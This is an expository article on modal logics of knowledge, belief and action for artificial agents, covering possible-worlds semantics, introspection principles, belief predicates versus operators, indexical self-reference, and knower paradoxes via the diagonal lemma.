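# Self-reference and modal operators in formal logics for artificial agents

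## Knowledge, belief and action as operators in an agent's logic

Logics for artificial agents are formal languages for describing what a computer system knows and believes and what its actions bring about. An agent can be a robot that delivers mail or a program that searches the internet for its user. Most of these logics descend from modal logic, which philosophers first developed to study necessity and possibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), G.H. von Wright began the formal study of knowledge in this style in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) became its foundational text. Many computer scientists and economists took up the subject from the 1980s on.

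An agent that plans has to reason about itself as well as its surroundings. It needs to recognize what it does not know, so that it can find out, and to work out the consequences of its own actions. A language rich enough to express this reasoning can contain sentences that refer to themselves, and a few of those lead to contradictions.

### The knowledge base as a theory

A common toy setting is the blocks world: a few blocks on a floor and a robot whose task is to stack them. In the version that Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, uses, a black block and a white block stand on the floor, and a dotted block sits on the black one. The robot's knowledge base, meaning the stock of sentences from which it reasons, contains

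KOn(black, floor), KOn(dotted, black), KOn(white, floor).

On(x, y) means that x is on y. K is a modal operator, a symbol that turns a formula into a new formula: Kφ reads "the agent knows that φ", and Bφ reads "the agent believes that φ". (Bolander himself prefers to treat knowledge as a predicate that applies to names of sentences. Nothing in the examples below turns on the difference.)

A bare list of sentences does not get the robot far. Suppose its user asks whether the black block is on the dotted one. No sentence in the list settles the matter, although the answer is obvious to anyone who knows that two blocks cannot each be on top of the other. Bolander therefore treats the knowledge base as a logical theory. The recorded sentences are its axioms, and rules of inference let the agent derive further sentences, the theorems. To say that the agent knows φ is then to say that Kφ is a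 theorem. The derivation for the black block runs as follows:

1. K∀x∀y(On(x, y) → ¬On(y, x)). This is an axiom: the robot knows the general law.
2. K(L → (On(dotted, black) → ¬On(black, dotted))), where L stands for the general law from line 1. The robot knows the theorems of logic, and this is one.
3. K(On(dotted, black) → ¬On(black, dotted)), from 1 and 2.
4. KOn(dotted, black), an axiom.
5. K¬On(black, dotted), from 3 and 4.

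Steps 3 and 5 assume that an agent who knows an implication and its first half also knows its second half. Ordinary logic does not supply this principle, because its rules of inference do not apply inside a K. Without it, the robot could have lines 1 and 4 but could not derive line 5.

A designer may also use the same theory to reason about the robot, and then line 5 ascribes knowledge to the robot, whatever its insides are like. Bolander calls this the external view. On the internal view, the theory is the agent's own reasoning mechanism. Externally, even a thermostat knows that the heat must go on when the room gets cold, although it contains no such sentence. People who analyse networks of processors usually take the external view and count a processor as knowing φ when φ is true in every overall state of the network that the processor cannot tell apart from the present one. Wooldridge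 (1992), in *The Logical Modelling of Computational Multi-Agent Systems*, quotes a description of such a model in which "knowledge is an external notion". Most formal results hold on either view, but their practical weight differs, because a paradox in an internal theory spoils the agent's own reasoning rather than a description of the agent.

Now put a fourth, striped block into the world without telling the robot, and ask the robot to place it on the dotted one. The sensible response is to ask where the striped block is. For that the robot has to register a gap in its own knowledge, and the sentence that does so has one K inside another:

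K¬KOn(striped, white)

In words, the robot knows that it does not know that the striped block is on the white one. This is weaker than K¬On(striped, white), which means the robot knows that the striped block is not on the white one.

### Possible worlds

On Hintikka's account, which is the usual one, Kφ is true when φ is true in every possible world that the agent's information leaves open. Suppose, as Bolander does, that the dotted block hides the white one from the robot. We can model this example with three worlds.

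| World | Dotted block on black block | White block on floor |
|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no |
| w3 | no | yes |

The robot can see that the dotted block is on the black one, so it can rule out w3, but it cannot tell w1 from w2. An arrow runs from one world to another exactly when the robot, if it were in the first, could not rule out the second. So w1 and w2 point to themselves and to each other, and w3 points only to itself. Logicians call these arrows the accessibility relation. Kφ is true at a world w exactly when φ is true at every world that w points to.

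At w1, KOn(dotted, black) is true because the dotted block is on the black one in both w1 and w2. KOn(white, floor) is false because the white block is not on the floor in w2. K¬KOn(white, floor) is true because w1 and w2 are the only worlds the robot considers possible, and in both it does not know that the white block is on the floor.

The same clause defines belief, but with a separate set of arrows, which need not lead back to the actual world. If the robot wrongly believes that someone has removed the white block, the only belief arrow from w1 goes to w2, and B¬On(white, floor) is true at w1 even though the white block is on the floor there. This does not imply that the robot stores a collection of worlds, since the method, as Wooldridge points out, is neutral about how an agent works inside.

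### The standard principles

Each of the usual principles about knowledge and belief, except the first two, matches a condition on the arrows. Most appear in the table with K, and their versions for belief use B instead.

| Principle | Formula | Plain reading | Condition on the arrows | Usual for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | An agent that knows an implication and its first half knows the second half | none | both |
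| Necessitation | from a proof of φ, infer Kφ | The agent knows whatever the logic proves | none | both |
| Factivity | Kφ → φ | Whatever the agent knows is true | every world points to itself | knowledge |
| Consistency of belief | ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ) | The agent never believes a sentence and its negation | every world points somewhere | both |
| Positive introspection | Kφ → KKφ | The agent knows what it knows | where two arrows lead in succession, one leads directly | both |
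| Negative introspection | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | The agent knows what it does not know | worlds to which one world points also point to each other | both, with dispute |

Necessitation is the rule that if φ is a theorem of the logic, so is Kφ. It differs from the formula φ → Kφ, which would mean that the agent knows every truth.

Factivity separates knowledge from belief, since an agent can believe something false but cannot know it. Reichgelt (1989), in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, reports a consensus on the system KD45 for belief, which contains everything in the table except factivity. Replacing consistency with factivity gives S5, the usual system for knowledge. Consistency still holds in S5, because whatever is known is true, and a sentence and its negation cannot both be true.

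Philosophers have been less content with these packages than computer scientists. Hintikka accepted positive introspection but rejected negative introspection. He argued that a state in which an agent has learned more may be compatible with what it knows now, but its present state is not compatible with what it knows in that later state. On this view, the arrows do not run both ways as S5 requires. Timothy Williamson objects even to positive introspection when knowledge rests on slightly inexact observation. Negative introspection is also hard to implement in a robot with a knowledge base. The robot can easily check that a sentence is missing from a list, but showing that the sentence cannot be derived is much harder, and in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", no general procedure can do it.

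Because of negative introspection, a KD45 agent also believes, of each sentence φ, that if it believes φ then φ is true, even though its beliefs may in fact be false. If the agent believes φ, then by closure it believes the weaker sentence Bφ → φ. If it does not believe φ, then by negative introspection it believes ¬Bφ, and by closure it again believes Bφ → φ. So B(Bφ → φ) holds in either case, which means the agent accepts the soundness schema, Bφ → φ, for its own beliefs. Bolander lists the agent's acceptance of this schema as a separate principle and finds it as natural for belief as for knowledge.

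Closure and necessitation together also make the agent logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every consequence of what it knows. In an example Wooldridge borrows from Kurt Konolige, "Hamlet's favourite colour is black" is logically equivalent to the same sentence with a hard mathematical theorem added to it, so an agent that believes the first automatically believes the second. No actual reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs. One response is to read Kφ as implicit knowledge, which is what the agent could in principle derive. This reading is suitable for showing that an agent will never derive a contradiction. Another response, from Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, counts a sentence as explicitly believed only if the agent both implicitly believes it and is aware of it. Konolige thought that this combination gained little.

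### Operators for action and intention

Dynamic logic, which computer scientists invented to reason about programs, has a name for each action. The formula [a]φ means "after action a, φ holds". If m is the action of putting the striped block on the dotted one, then [m]On(striped, dotted) describes its intended effect. Each action has its own arrows, which lead from a world to the worlds where the action could end. [a]φ is true at a world when φ is true at the end of every a-arrow that leaves it. The formula ⟨a⟩φ means that at least one way of performing a ends with φ true. Actions can be combined by sequence, choice, repetition and testing. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) gives the example of felling a tree by checking that it is still standing, chopping, and repeating both steps until a check finds it down.

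If no a-arrow leaves a world, then [a]φ is true there for every φ, even a contradiction (⊥). Some versions of the logic give each world a single future and draw arrows only for what will happen. The course slides *Intentionality* use such a version, in which [takeTrain]⊥ means that the agent will not take the train. An agent that has proved this about itself can also prove anything about what would follow if it took the train, including both that it would be rich and that it would be poor.

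The other main tradition does not name actions. Its operator, "the agent sees to it that φ", or stit for short, identifies an action with its result. Time branches into possible histories, and at each moment the agent's choice narrows which histories remain possible. In the simplest version, named after Brian Chellas, the agent sees to it that φ if φ is true on every history that its present choice leaves open, whatever other agents do. By this definition, every agent sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4. A stricter version, the deliberative stit, therefore also requires that φ was not already settled.

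A formula can combine knowledge and action operators. Herzig and colleagues discuss the principle K[a]φ → [a]Kφ: if the agent knows that φ will hold after action a, then after a it knows that φ holds. An agent that forgets violates this principle. The converse, [a]Kφ → K[a]φ, fails for any action that brings in new information. For example, if the robot in w1 looks behind the dotted block, it will then know that the white block is on the floor. Beforehand, it does not know that the white block will be there after it looks, because for all it knows, the robot is in w2.

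Intention needs more than this. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that desires do not lead straight to action, and that intention comes in between as an attitude of its own. Logics with separate operators for all of these attitudes go by the name belief-desire-intention, or BDI. The best-known early one is due to Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), who took belief and goal as basic and defined intention from them. An agent has a persistent goal that p if it believes p to be false now, wants p to become true later, and will not drop the goal before it believes either that p has come true or that p never will. Intending to do a is then a persistent goal of a particular sort, which Wooldridge gives as

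(INTEND x a) = (P-GOAL x [DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a]).

In the formula, HAPPENS a means that a comes next, BEL x means that agent x believes this, the question mark turns that belief into a test, and the semicolon means "followed by". So x intends a when it has the persistent goal of having done a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. A robot that knocks the striped block onto the dotted one by accident has therefore not carried out its intention. Because the formula contains a belief about the agent's own next action, an agent that reasons in such a logic has beliefs about its own coming choices.

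### Why one contradiction is enough

In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. Suppose the knowledge base yields both φ and ¬φ, and let ψ be any sentence. From φ, we can infer φ or ψ. Since ¬φ rules out φ, ψ follows. A robot with an inconsistent knowledge base can therefore prove that the striped block is on the dotted one and that it is on the floor, or that a given move achieves the goal and that it does not. The argument does not depend on the subject of φ, so a contradiction about an odd sentence that appears in no plan does as much damage as a contradiction about the blocks.

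If Bφ and B¬φ are both theorems, closure and necessitation carry the same argument through inside the operator, and Bψ follows for every ψ. An external theory can remain consistent and correctly describe an agent that believes everything. In the possible-worlds picture, that agent is in a world with no belief arrows leaving it. But if the theory includes consistency of belief as an axiom, the theory itself is inconsistent. Factivity has the same effect for knowledge, since Kφ and K¬φ give φ and ¬φ.

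People can hold conflicting beliefs without concluding that everything is true. Konolige therefore required only that an agent never believe both a sentence and its negation, and allowed its beliefs to be jointly inconsistent in ways it has not noticed. This means giving up full deductive closure. An agent could also retract beliefs when it meets a contradiction. Bolander accepts this but insists that an agent should recover differently from a mistake than from a paradox, because it can withdraw a faulty observation, but a paradox may not involve one.

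### Nesting is not self-reference

K¬KOn(striped, white) looks like a candidate for trouble, since in it the agent's knowledge is about the agent's knowledge. To decide such cases Bolander draws a dependency graph, whose nodes are the sentences of the language. An edge runs from Kφ to φ, from a compound sentence to its immediate parts, and from a general sentence to each of its instances. A sentence refers to itself if some path leads from it back to itself. Here the path is

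K¬KOn(striped, white) → ¬KOn(striped, white) → KOn(striped, white) → On(striped, white),

and it ends at a sentence about two blocks. Every step strips off a symbol, so no such path can return to its start, however many operators stand in front. The agent is talking about itself, but the sentence is not. To close the loop, a sentence would have to reach itself by some route other than containing itself, for instance through a name or description that picks it out, and a belief predicate, which applies to names of sentences, opens just such a route.

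## What an agent can say about itself with operators and with predicates

Writers on logic and artificial intelligence use "self-reference" for at least four things: an agent having beliefs about its own beliefs, making general statements about those beliefs, using a sentence that refers to itself, and thinking of itself as "I". These call for different formal languages and carry different risks.

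| Kind | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nested belief | "I do not know where the striped block is" | ¬∃y KOn(striped, y) |
| Quantifying over one's own beliefs | "Some of my beliefs are false" | ∃x(Bx ∧ ¬True(x)) |
| A sentence about itself | "I do not believe this sentence" | ∀x(Dx → ¬Bx), where D is true of this formula only |
| First-person reference | "I am making a mess" | MakingMess(i) |

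In the first formula, the variable y ranges over the floor and the blocks. Like K¬KOn(striped, white), the formula is not about itself.

In "some of my beliefs are false", the variable ranges over sentences, including this one. If a robot believes this sentence, the sentence is one of the beliefs it refers to. Such self-reference is often harmless. Haas (1983), in *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge*, gives the example of a person who notices that he never forgets anything that interests him strongly. If this belief itself interests him strongly, it is about itself, and probably true of itself. Similarly, a robot that retrieves beliefs from memory by matching patterns needs a belief that describes the pattern-matcher, and it can retrieve that belief by the same method. Haas rejected Konolige's earlier proposal of a hierarchy of languages, each able to describe only the languages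 below it, because it rules out such ordinary beliefs.

"I do not believe this sentence" is about only itself. The formula in the table adapts one of Bolander's. D is a description that happens to fit a single sentence, and there is no obvious reason for an agent to lack one. Theories that can name their own sentences contain similar formulas even if nobody supplies D.

### First-person reference

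Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes how he once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker each time he circled the counter. Finally he realized that he was the shopper and rearranged the sack in his cart.

John Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Perry argues that no name or description can replace "I" in explaining why he stopped. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would have made him look in his own cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry. The description "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi" fails for the same reason, and it might not even fit him, since he could have forgotten that he had shaved. He could even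 see himself in a mirror, take the reflection for another shopper, believe of that man that he was making a mess, and keep walking. "Now" works like "I". A professor who has known all day that a meeting starts at noon gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now. Perry calls such words essential indexicals. An indexical is a word whose reference depends on who uses it, when and where.

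Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, concluded that the possible-worlds account of belief needed to change. He imagines two gods who know exactly which world they live in, and so know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, so they must lack some knowledge that is not knowledge of a proposition. Lewis proposes that believing always means ascribing a property to oneself, such as the property of living on the tallest mountain. Believing a proposition is then a special case. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does.

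In *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans*, Lespérance and Levesque point out that a robot can act on an object if it knows the object's position relative to itself, without knowing its absolute position. To navigate by a map, the robot has to relate relative positions to absolute ones. Their later article, *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* (1995), concludes that the knowledge required for action is generally indexical.

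Haas gives his robot a constant, Me, which he calls its selfname. To close its hand, the robot sends a command containing Me and a variable for the present time to its effectors, the devices that move it. A command with another name for the robot might describe the same movement, but the effectors need not accept it. *Now* argues against the usual AI practice of building indexicals into the language of an agent's beliefs, and locates them in the interaction between reasoning and acting. Haas's selfname combines elements of both approaches. It is an ordinary constant in the robot's language, but it works like "I" because of how the sensors and effectors use it.

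None of this requires a sentence that refers to itself. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* sets out a small language with names, predicates, a term i for "I", and a verb "knows" that combines with an agent and a sentence. It has no quantifiers and no names for sentences, so a sentence can only be about the shorter sentences inside it. The example is Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac whom Perry invented. Lingens is lost in the Stanford library and has read a biography of himself without recognizing its subject. He now feels hungry. For all he knows, he could be either of two people:

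- Lingens, in the actual world, where Lingens is hungry;
- another man, in a second world, where that man is hungry and Lingens is not.

"I am hungry" is true in both cases, so Lingens knows that he is hungry. "Lingens is hungry" is false in the second case, so he does not know that Lingens is hungry. First-person reference therefore does not require sentences that refer to themselves. A sentence can also refer to itself without using "I", as "This sentence contains fewer than a hundred letters" does.

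Adding i disturbs the standard principles, though mostly through a quirk of grammar. The formula for factivity can fail because i changes its reference inside "knows". When the other man uses the formula "if Lingens knows that i is hungry, then i is hungry", the first i stands for Lingens and the second for the speaker.

The failure of negative introspection matters more. Lingens is hungry, so he does not know that Lingens is not hungry. But he also does not know that Lingens lacks this knowledge, because as far as he can tell, Lingens is somewhere else, recently fed and aware of it. An agent that knows itself only under a name can therefore fail to know what the bearer of that name does not know. If i is the only term for an agent, the usual principles hold.

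The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thinks Lewis's two gods are impossible. In his view, someone who is unsure who he is must also be unsure which world he is in, as Lingens is. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further in 2013 and called the entire topic an illusion. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, replied that there are essential indexicals in the sense he had intended, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* judges his case against Cappelen and Dever devastating. Whoever is right, a robot that has a block's coordinates but not its own does not know which way to reach.

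### What a belief predicate adds

If K is an operator, it applies to formulas. A variable such as x is a term, an expression that stands for a thing, so Kx is not well formed. A predicate applies to terms, so if K is a predicate, Kx is well formed and means that the agent knows the sentence x. If ⌜φ⌝ is a name for the sentence φ, then K(⌜φ⌝) means that the agent knows φ. Logicians often shorten K(⌜φ⌝) to Kφ, which makes the two treatments look the same.

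One can translate every operator sentence into a predicate sentence by naming the formulas that follow each K. The standard example of a sentence with no counterpart in the usual operator languages is "Bill knows everything Sue knows":

∀x(K_Sue x → K_Bill x)

Bolander describes a case where this would be useful. Bill and Sue are programs that search the internet for information about cool jazz and report to a third program, Ole. Ole learns that Bill has visited every site that Sue has visited, and infers that Bill knows at least as much about cool jazz as she does. He can then question Bill alone and give Sue another task. Predicates also shorten what the robot has to say about the striped block. Instead of using operators to deny, for each possible position, that it knows the block is there, the robot can use a predicate to say that it knows no sentence about the striped block: ¬∃x(About(x,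 striped) ∧ Kx).

Bolander also says that "every agent knows that the dotted block is on the black one" needs predicates, because the usual modal languages have a separate operator for each agent. This example is weaker because it quantifies over agents, not over what they know. In the language of the Lingens example, "knows" already takes a term for the agent, so with variables for agents added, such a language could express the sentence and still treat "knows" as an operator.

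John McCarthy argued that agents will sometimes need an attitude their designers did not foresee, and that adding one should involve "no more fuss than introducing a new predicate". With a knowledge predicate, an agent can define "knows more than", "knows something about" and even common knowledge (what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on). With operators, the designer would have to add each of these to the language, along with its axioms. Bolander accepts this argument, but it covers only attitudes the agent can define in terms of knowledge. For fear or hope, someone has to supply new axioms in either treatment.

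Another argument for a knowledge predicate is that it does not force logical omniscience on the agent. The predicate is true of whatever set of sentences we choose, and the set can contain one of two equivalent sentences without the other. Haas relies heavily on this. His robot believes only the sentences it can retrieve from memory in constant time, so it does not believe something it would need ten minutes to work out. Students who believe the axioms of set theory need not believe that every set can be well-ordered, which is a hard consequence of those axioms. Someone who believes that snow is white also need not believe that he believes it, and so on to the 500th level.

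Predicates allow a theory to avoid omniscience, but any theory that includes closure and necessitation still has it. Some operator logics also avoid omniscience, for instance by adding impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail. Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, regards the choice between operators and predicates as secondary here. With either, we have to say which beliefs follow from which. He defines belief by what a limited retrieval procedure returns. You probably believe that Copenhagen is north of Rome even if you have never thought about it, but you would have to calculate before you believed that 4567 is a prime number.

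### The case for operators

The main argument for operators is that we know the standard systems are consistent. S5 and KD45 have models, such as the three-world model of the robot and the block it cannot see, and no contradiction is true at any world of a model. Richard Montague and Richmond Thomason proved that the same principles can contradict each other if K is a predicate and the theory can name its own sentences. Bolander, who prefers predicates, calls this the most important argument against them. We can restore consistency only by restricting the language or weakening the principles.

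Propositional modal logic, which has no quantifiers, is also decidable, meaning that a computer can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. First-order logic is only semi-decidable, because a search will eventually find a proof of any theorem but may never end for other formulas. The advantage of propositional modal logic comes from leaving out quantifiers, since a modal logic that quantifies over blocks contains first-order logic and is therefore no more decidable.

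Some philosophers prefer operators because they think that we believe propositions, not sentences. Two agents can believe that snow is white even if they store the belief in different internal languages. Haas concedes that people, machines and Martians might do this, and sets the problem aside by assuming that all agents use the same language. But if propositions are sets of possible worlds, they can't distinguish some different beliefs. As Lewis acknowledges, 2 + 2 = 4 and 123 + 456 = 579 are true in exactly the same worlds, yet believing one is not the same as believing the other.

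An operator language can also have variables that take the place of formulas. If p is such a variable, K p is well formed, and "Bill knows everything Sue knows" becomes

∀p(K_Sue p → K_Bill p).

Higher-order modal logics allow variables that range over propositions. Bolander says that these logics might handle his examples but that he has not investigated them. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* notes that with such variables factivity can be stated once, as the claim that all known propositions are true, instead of with a separate formula for each sentence. Quantifying over knowledge therefore requires a predicate only when the wording matters, as it does for a belief about which sentences a pattern-matcher will retrieve.

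An agent may also be able to express a thought that it cannot believe. "Some of my beliefs are false" can be written as ∃p(Bp ∧ ¬p). In a KD45 model, the agent has the same beliefs in every world it considers possible, and those beliefs are all true in each of these worlds. The agent therefore cannot believe that it has a false belief, although it may well have one.

### Looking up a number in order to dial it

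Suppose a robot has to call Mary but doesn't know her number, which is 5766. It plans to look the number up in a directory (action a) and then dial it (action b). Robert Moore, whose theory Haas sets out and criticizes, held that an agent can perform an action only if it knows what the action's parameters are. For dialing, the parameter is the number. In Moore's possible-worlds account, the robot knows Mary's number if the number is the same in every world compatible with the robot's information. Knowing that Mary and Bill have the same number is not enough, because Bill's number can differ between these worlds.

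The robot can start the plan without knowing Mary's number. Morgenstern (1987), in *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans*, derives the knowledge a complex action requires from the knowledge its parts require. For this plan, the robot must know how to look up a number when it starts, and must know Mary's number after looking it up. To choose the plan sensibly, it must also believe in advance that it will know the number in time.

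Haas objects to Moore's account of knowing a number. Six times thirty-one squared is 5766 in every possible world, but someone who knows Mary's number only under that description has to do some arithmetic before calling her. Haas asks what the robot needs to write a dialing program. The program looks for the button marked 5, pushes it, then looks for the button marked 7, and so on, so the robot needs the Arabic numeral, which it can match to the marks on the buttons. This also explains why it cannot dial in the dark.

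A knowledge predicate lets us include this requirement:

∃n(Numeral(n) ∧ K(eq(⌜phone(Mary)⌝, n)))

Here, the function eq joins two expressions into an equation, so ⌜phone(Mary)⌝ and the numeral 5766 give the sentence "phone(Mary) = 5766". The variable n stays outside the quotation marks so that the quantifier can bind it. By contrast, the formula K∃n(phone(Mary) = n) means only that the robot knows that Mary has a number. Schubert shows that an ordinary quantifier in front of "know" is still too weak. If I know that Bill has the easiest phone number, there is something that I know to be his number, but I may be unable to tell you what it is. Schubert also solves this by quantifying over expressions.

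Let N stand for the displayed formula. Using Haas's account of memory, perception and inference, the robot can reason about the plan as follows.

1. It searches its memory for a sentence that equates Mary's number with a numeral, and the search returns nothing. It knows that the search would have found any such belief, so it concludes ¬N.
2. It believes that the directory shows the numeral for Mary's number next to her name, though it does not know which numeral this is.
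3. It knows that it comes to believe what its sensors report. So after a, there will be some numeral that it believes to be next to Mary's name.
4. It checks whether it will then be able to infer her number. Haas has agents predict each other's inferences by going through the reasoning themselves, with a new constant, C, for any expression they do not know. The robot can do this for its own later reasoning. From "C is next to Mary's name" and its belief about the directory, it derives "phone(Mary) = C". The derivation works whichever numeral replaces C.
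5. It concludes [a]N: after looking the number up, it will know it. Since it can write the dialing program for any numeral, it also concludes that it will then be able to perform b.

The position of the quantifier matters. The robot believes that after *a* there will be some numeral that it knows to be Mary's number, but there is no particular numeral that it already believes it will then know to be her number. An operator logic can draw the same distinction by using Moore's test for knowing the number instead of requiring a numeral.

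The plan also depends on the robot's memory. If the robot forgets the number between the two actions, or has stored it but cannot retrieve it, it has nothing to give the dialing program. A logic whose agents are omniscient also leaves out the work in step 4. Haas complains that a planner based on such a logic would have no reason to plan inferences, since it would treat them as instantaneous. If the directory gave Mary's number as 6 × 31², the robot would need to allow time for the multiplication.

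## How a formula comes to refer to itself

A sentence can refer to a block by containing a name for it. But under the usual way of naming sentences, no sentence can contain its own name, because the name would be longer than the sentence. Logicians have found other ways to make a sentence refer to itself. Only some of these methods allow sentences such as "I do not know this".

### Coding and the diagonal lemma

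Coding assigns a number to each sentence, so that a theory about numbers can also be about its own sentences. In the coding that Bolander uses, every symbol has a number, such as 3 for a left bracket, 5 for a right bracket and 9 for "not". To code a string of symbols, we take the prime numbers in order, raise each to the number of the corresponding symbol, and multiply the results. The string "()" becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factoring 1944 gives back the exponents 3 and 5 and therefore the string, so no two strings share a code. The name ⌜φ⌝ is the numeral for the code of φ. In the formal language, this numeral is a 0 with that many copies of the symbol for "the number after" in front of it.

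The numeral for n therefore has more than n symbols. The code of a string is always larger than the number of symbols in it, so any sentence that contains the numeral for n has a code larger than n. This means that no sentence can contain the numeral for its own code.

But a sentence can contain a description that fits only itself. The diagonal function, d, supplies the description. It takes a formula with one free variable and puts the formula's own name in place of the variable:

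d(⌜φ(x)⌝) = ⌜φ(⌜φ(x)⌝)⌝

The following English sentence, adapted from one by W.V. Quine, works in a similar way: "is not known when preceded by its own quotation" is not known when preceded by its own quotation. To find the sentence this is about, we write the quoted phrase with its own quotation in front of it. The result is the sentence we started with.

Even a weak theory of arithmetic can represent any function that a computer can calculate, including d. Bolander uses Robinson's Q, which contains little more than the basic rules for addition and multiplication. Q can therefore express d(x) = y as a formula, Diag(x, y). Whenever d(m) = n, Q proves Diag(m, n) and proves that n is the only number y for which Diag(m, y) holds.

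Let γ(x) be any formula with x as its only free variable. It expresses some property of sentences. Now define

α(x) = ∀y(Diag(x, y) → γ(y))

β = α(⌜α⌝) = ∀y(Diag(⌜α⌝, y) → γ(y)).

In words, β means that the formula d produces from α has the property γ. Since d produces that formula by putting α's name into α, and the result is β, β refers to itself. The diagonal lemma states that the theory proves β ↔ γ(⌜β⌝).

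From left to right:

1. Assume β.
2. β holds for every y, so it holds for ⌜β⌝: Diag(⌜α⌝, ⌜β⌝) → γ(⌜β⌝).
3. The theory proves Diag(⌜α⌝, ⌜β⌝), because d(⌜α⌝) = ⌜β⌝. So γ(⌜β⌝).

From right to left:

1. Assume γ(⌜β⌝), and let y be any number for which Diag(⌜α⌝, y) holds.
2. The theory proves that ⌜β⌝ is the only such number, so y = ⌜β⌝.
3. Equal things have the same properties, so γ(y).
4. Since y could be any such number, ∀y(Diag(⌜α⌝, y) → γ(y)), which is β.

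Logicians call β a fixed point of γ. If γ(x) is ¬K(x), the lemma gives

β ↔ ¬K(⌜β⌝).

This β is a knower sentence, equivalent to "this sentence is not known". The proof uses arithmetic and logic but no principle about knowledge, so a designer cannot get rid of β by choosing different axioms for K. β leads to a contradiction only when the theory also contains certain standard principles about knowledge.

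The proof also works for several formulas at once, as *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* points out. Two sentences G and H can therefore each refer to itself through the other, with G equivalent to "Sue knows H" and H equivalent to "Bill does not know G".

The lemma proves only an equivalence, which is not enough for self-reference. Take the property of containing a zero. The theory proves 0 = 0 and also proves that the sentence "0 = 0" contains a zero, so it proves that the two are equivalent. This makes 0 = 0 a fixed point of the property, even though it is about a number, not about itself. Raymond Smullyan, in *Languages in which self reference is possible*, describes such sentences as self-referential "in a purely extensional sense", meaning that only their truth conditions match. The β in the proof can more plausibly be said to refer to itself, because it contains a description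 that only β satisfies.

### Adding self-reference by hand

The usual operator languages have no names for sentences, so the diagonal lemma does not apply to them. We can instead add the equivalence as an axiom:

p ↔ ¬Bp

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) takes this approach from Smullyan. A reflective agent, in Ahrenbach's sense, can form beliefs about sentences that satisfy equivalences of the general form p ↔ (Bp → q), where p means "if I believe this sentence, then q". When q is a contradiction, this reduces to p ↔ ¬Bp.

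Smullyan's logic puzzles show that the equivalence can hold even if no sentence refers to itself. On an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, a native says to a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let p be the sentence "The native is a knight." What the native said is true if he is a knight and false if he is a knave. So p is true exactly when the visitor never believes it, even though p is about the native and not about itself.

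This method's drawback is that it assumes what the diagonal lemma proves, so if p ↔ ¬Bp clashes with the rest of a logic, the logic's defenders can reject the new axiom and keep everything else. Ahrenbach replies that people can reason about self-referential sentences, so a logic without such sentences does not describe humanlike agents. He adds that many of these logics already contain self-reference because they include common knowledge. The first reply is stronger, since common knowledge requires a much milder kind of fixed point.

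We can also give the language a term for "this sentence". Bolander mentions Smullyan's term σ, which always denotes the formula it occurs in, and a similar term, "this", in the work of Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy. With σ, the knower sentence is ¬K(σ). However, σ refers to something different when we move it to another sentence, so ordinary inferences can fail. For example, we can normally infer the first half of a conjunction from the whole. But "This sentence has more than ten words, and the black block is on the floor" is true if the block is there, while "This sentence has more than ten words" is false on its own.

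### Self-reference as a cycle

In Bolander's dependency graph, a sentence refers to itself if it lies on a cycle. This definition covers sentences built in different ways. Let δ be the sentence ∀x(Dx → ¬Kx), where D is true of δ and nothing else. The cycle runs as follows:

1. δ is a general sentence, so an edge leads from it to each of its instances. One of them is about δ itself: Dδ → ¬Kδ.
2. An edge leads from this conditional to its second half, ¬Kδ.
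3. An edge leads from ¬Kδ to Kδ.
4. An edge leads from Kδ back to δ.

The first three steps each remove a logical symbol. The fourth can restore them all, because one of the few terms in K(⌜δ⌝) can name a sentence of any complexity, even though K(⌜δ⌝) itself is just a predicate applied to those terms. Bolander proves that every cycle also passes through a general sentence in which K applies to a variable, as in δ. The knower sentence from the diagonal lemma lies on a cycle of the same shape, with Diag in place of D.

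What D is true of does not affect whether the graph has a cycle. Suppose D were true only of On(striped, white). Then δ would mean that the robot does not know that the striped block is on the white one. Step 1 would still be available, so δ would still count as self-referential in the graph. By the same reasoning, "Bill knows everything Sue knows" refers to itself. In the graph, a general sentence counts as referring to everything in its domain, and on that reading self-reference is hard to avoid. *Self-reference and Logic* (Bolander, 2005) shows that if a language can refer to all of its own sentences, then any sentence that refers to everything refers to itself.

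This broad definition covers one dangerous case that looks innocent, the robot's sentence "I know no sentence about the striped block." Bolander first counts a sentence as being about a block if it contains the block's name. If the robot knows this sentence, then by factivity the sentence is true, and the robot knows no sentence about the striped block. But the sentence itself contains the block's name, so the robot does not know it, which is a contradiction. Under this definition of "about", the robot can therefore never know that it knows no sentence about the striped block, even when that is true.

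A cycle does not always produce a paradox. "This sentence is true" and "this sentence is not true" have the same graph, a single point with an arrow back to itself, because the graph does not record negation. The first sentence can consistently be either true or false, but assigning either value to the second leads to a contradiction.

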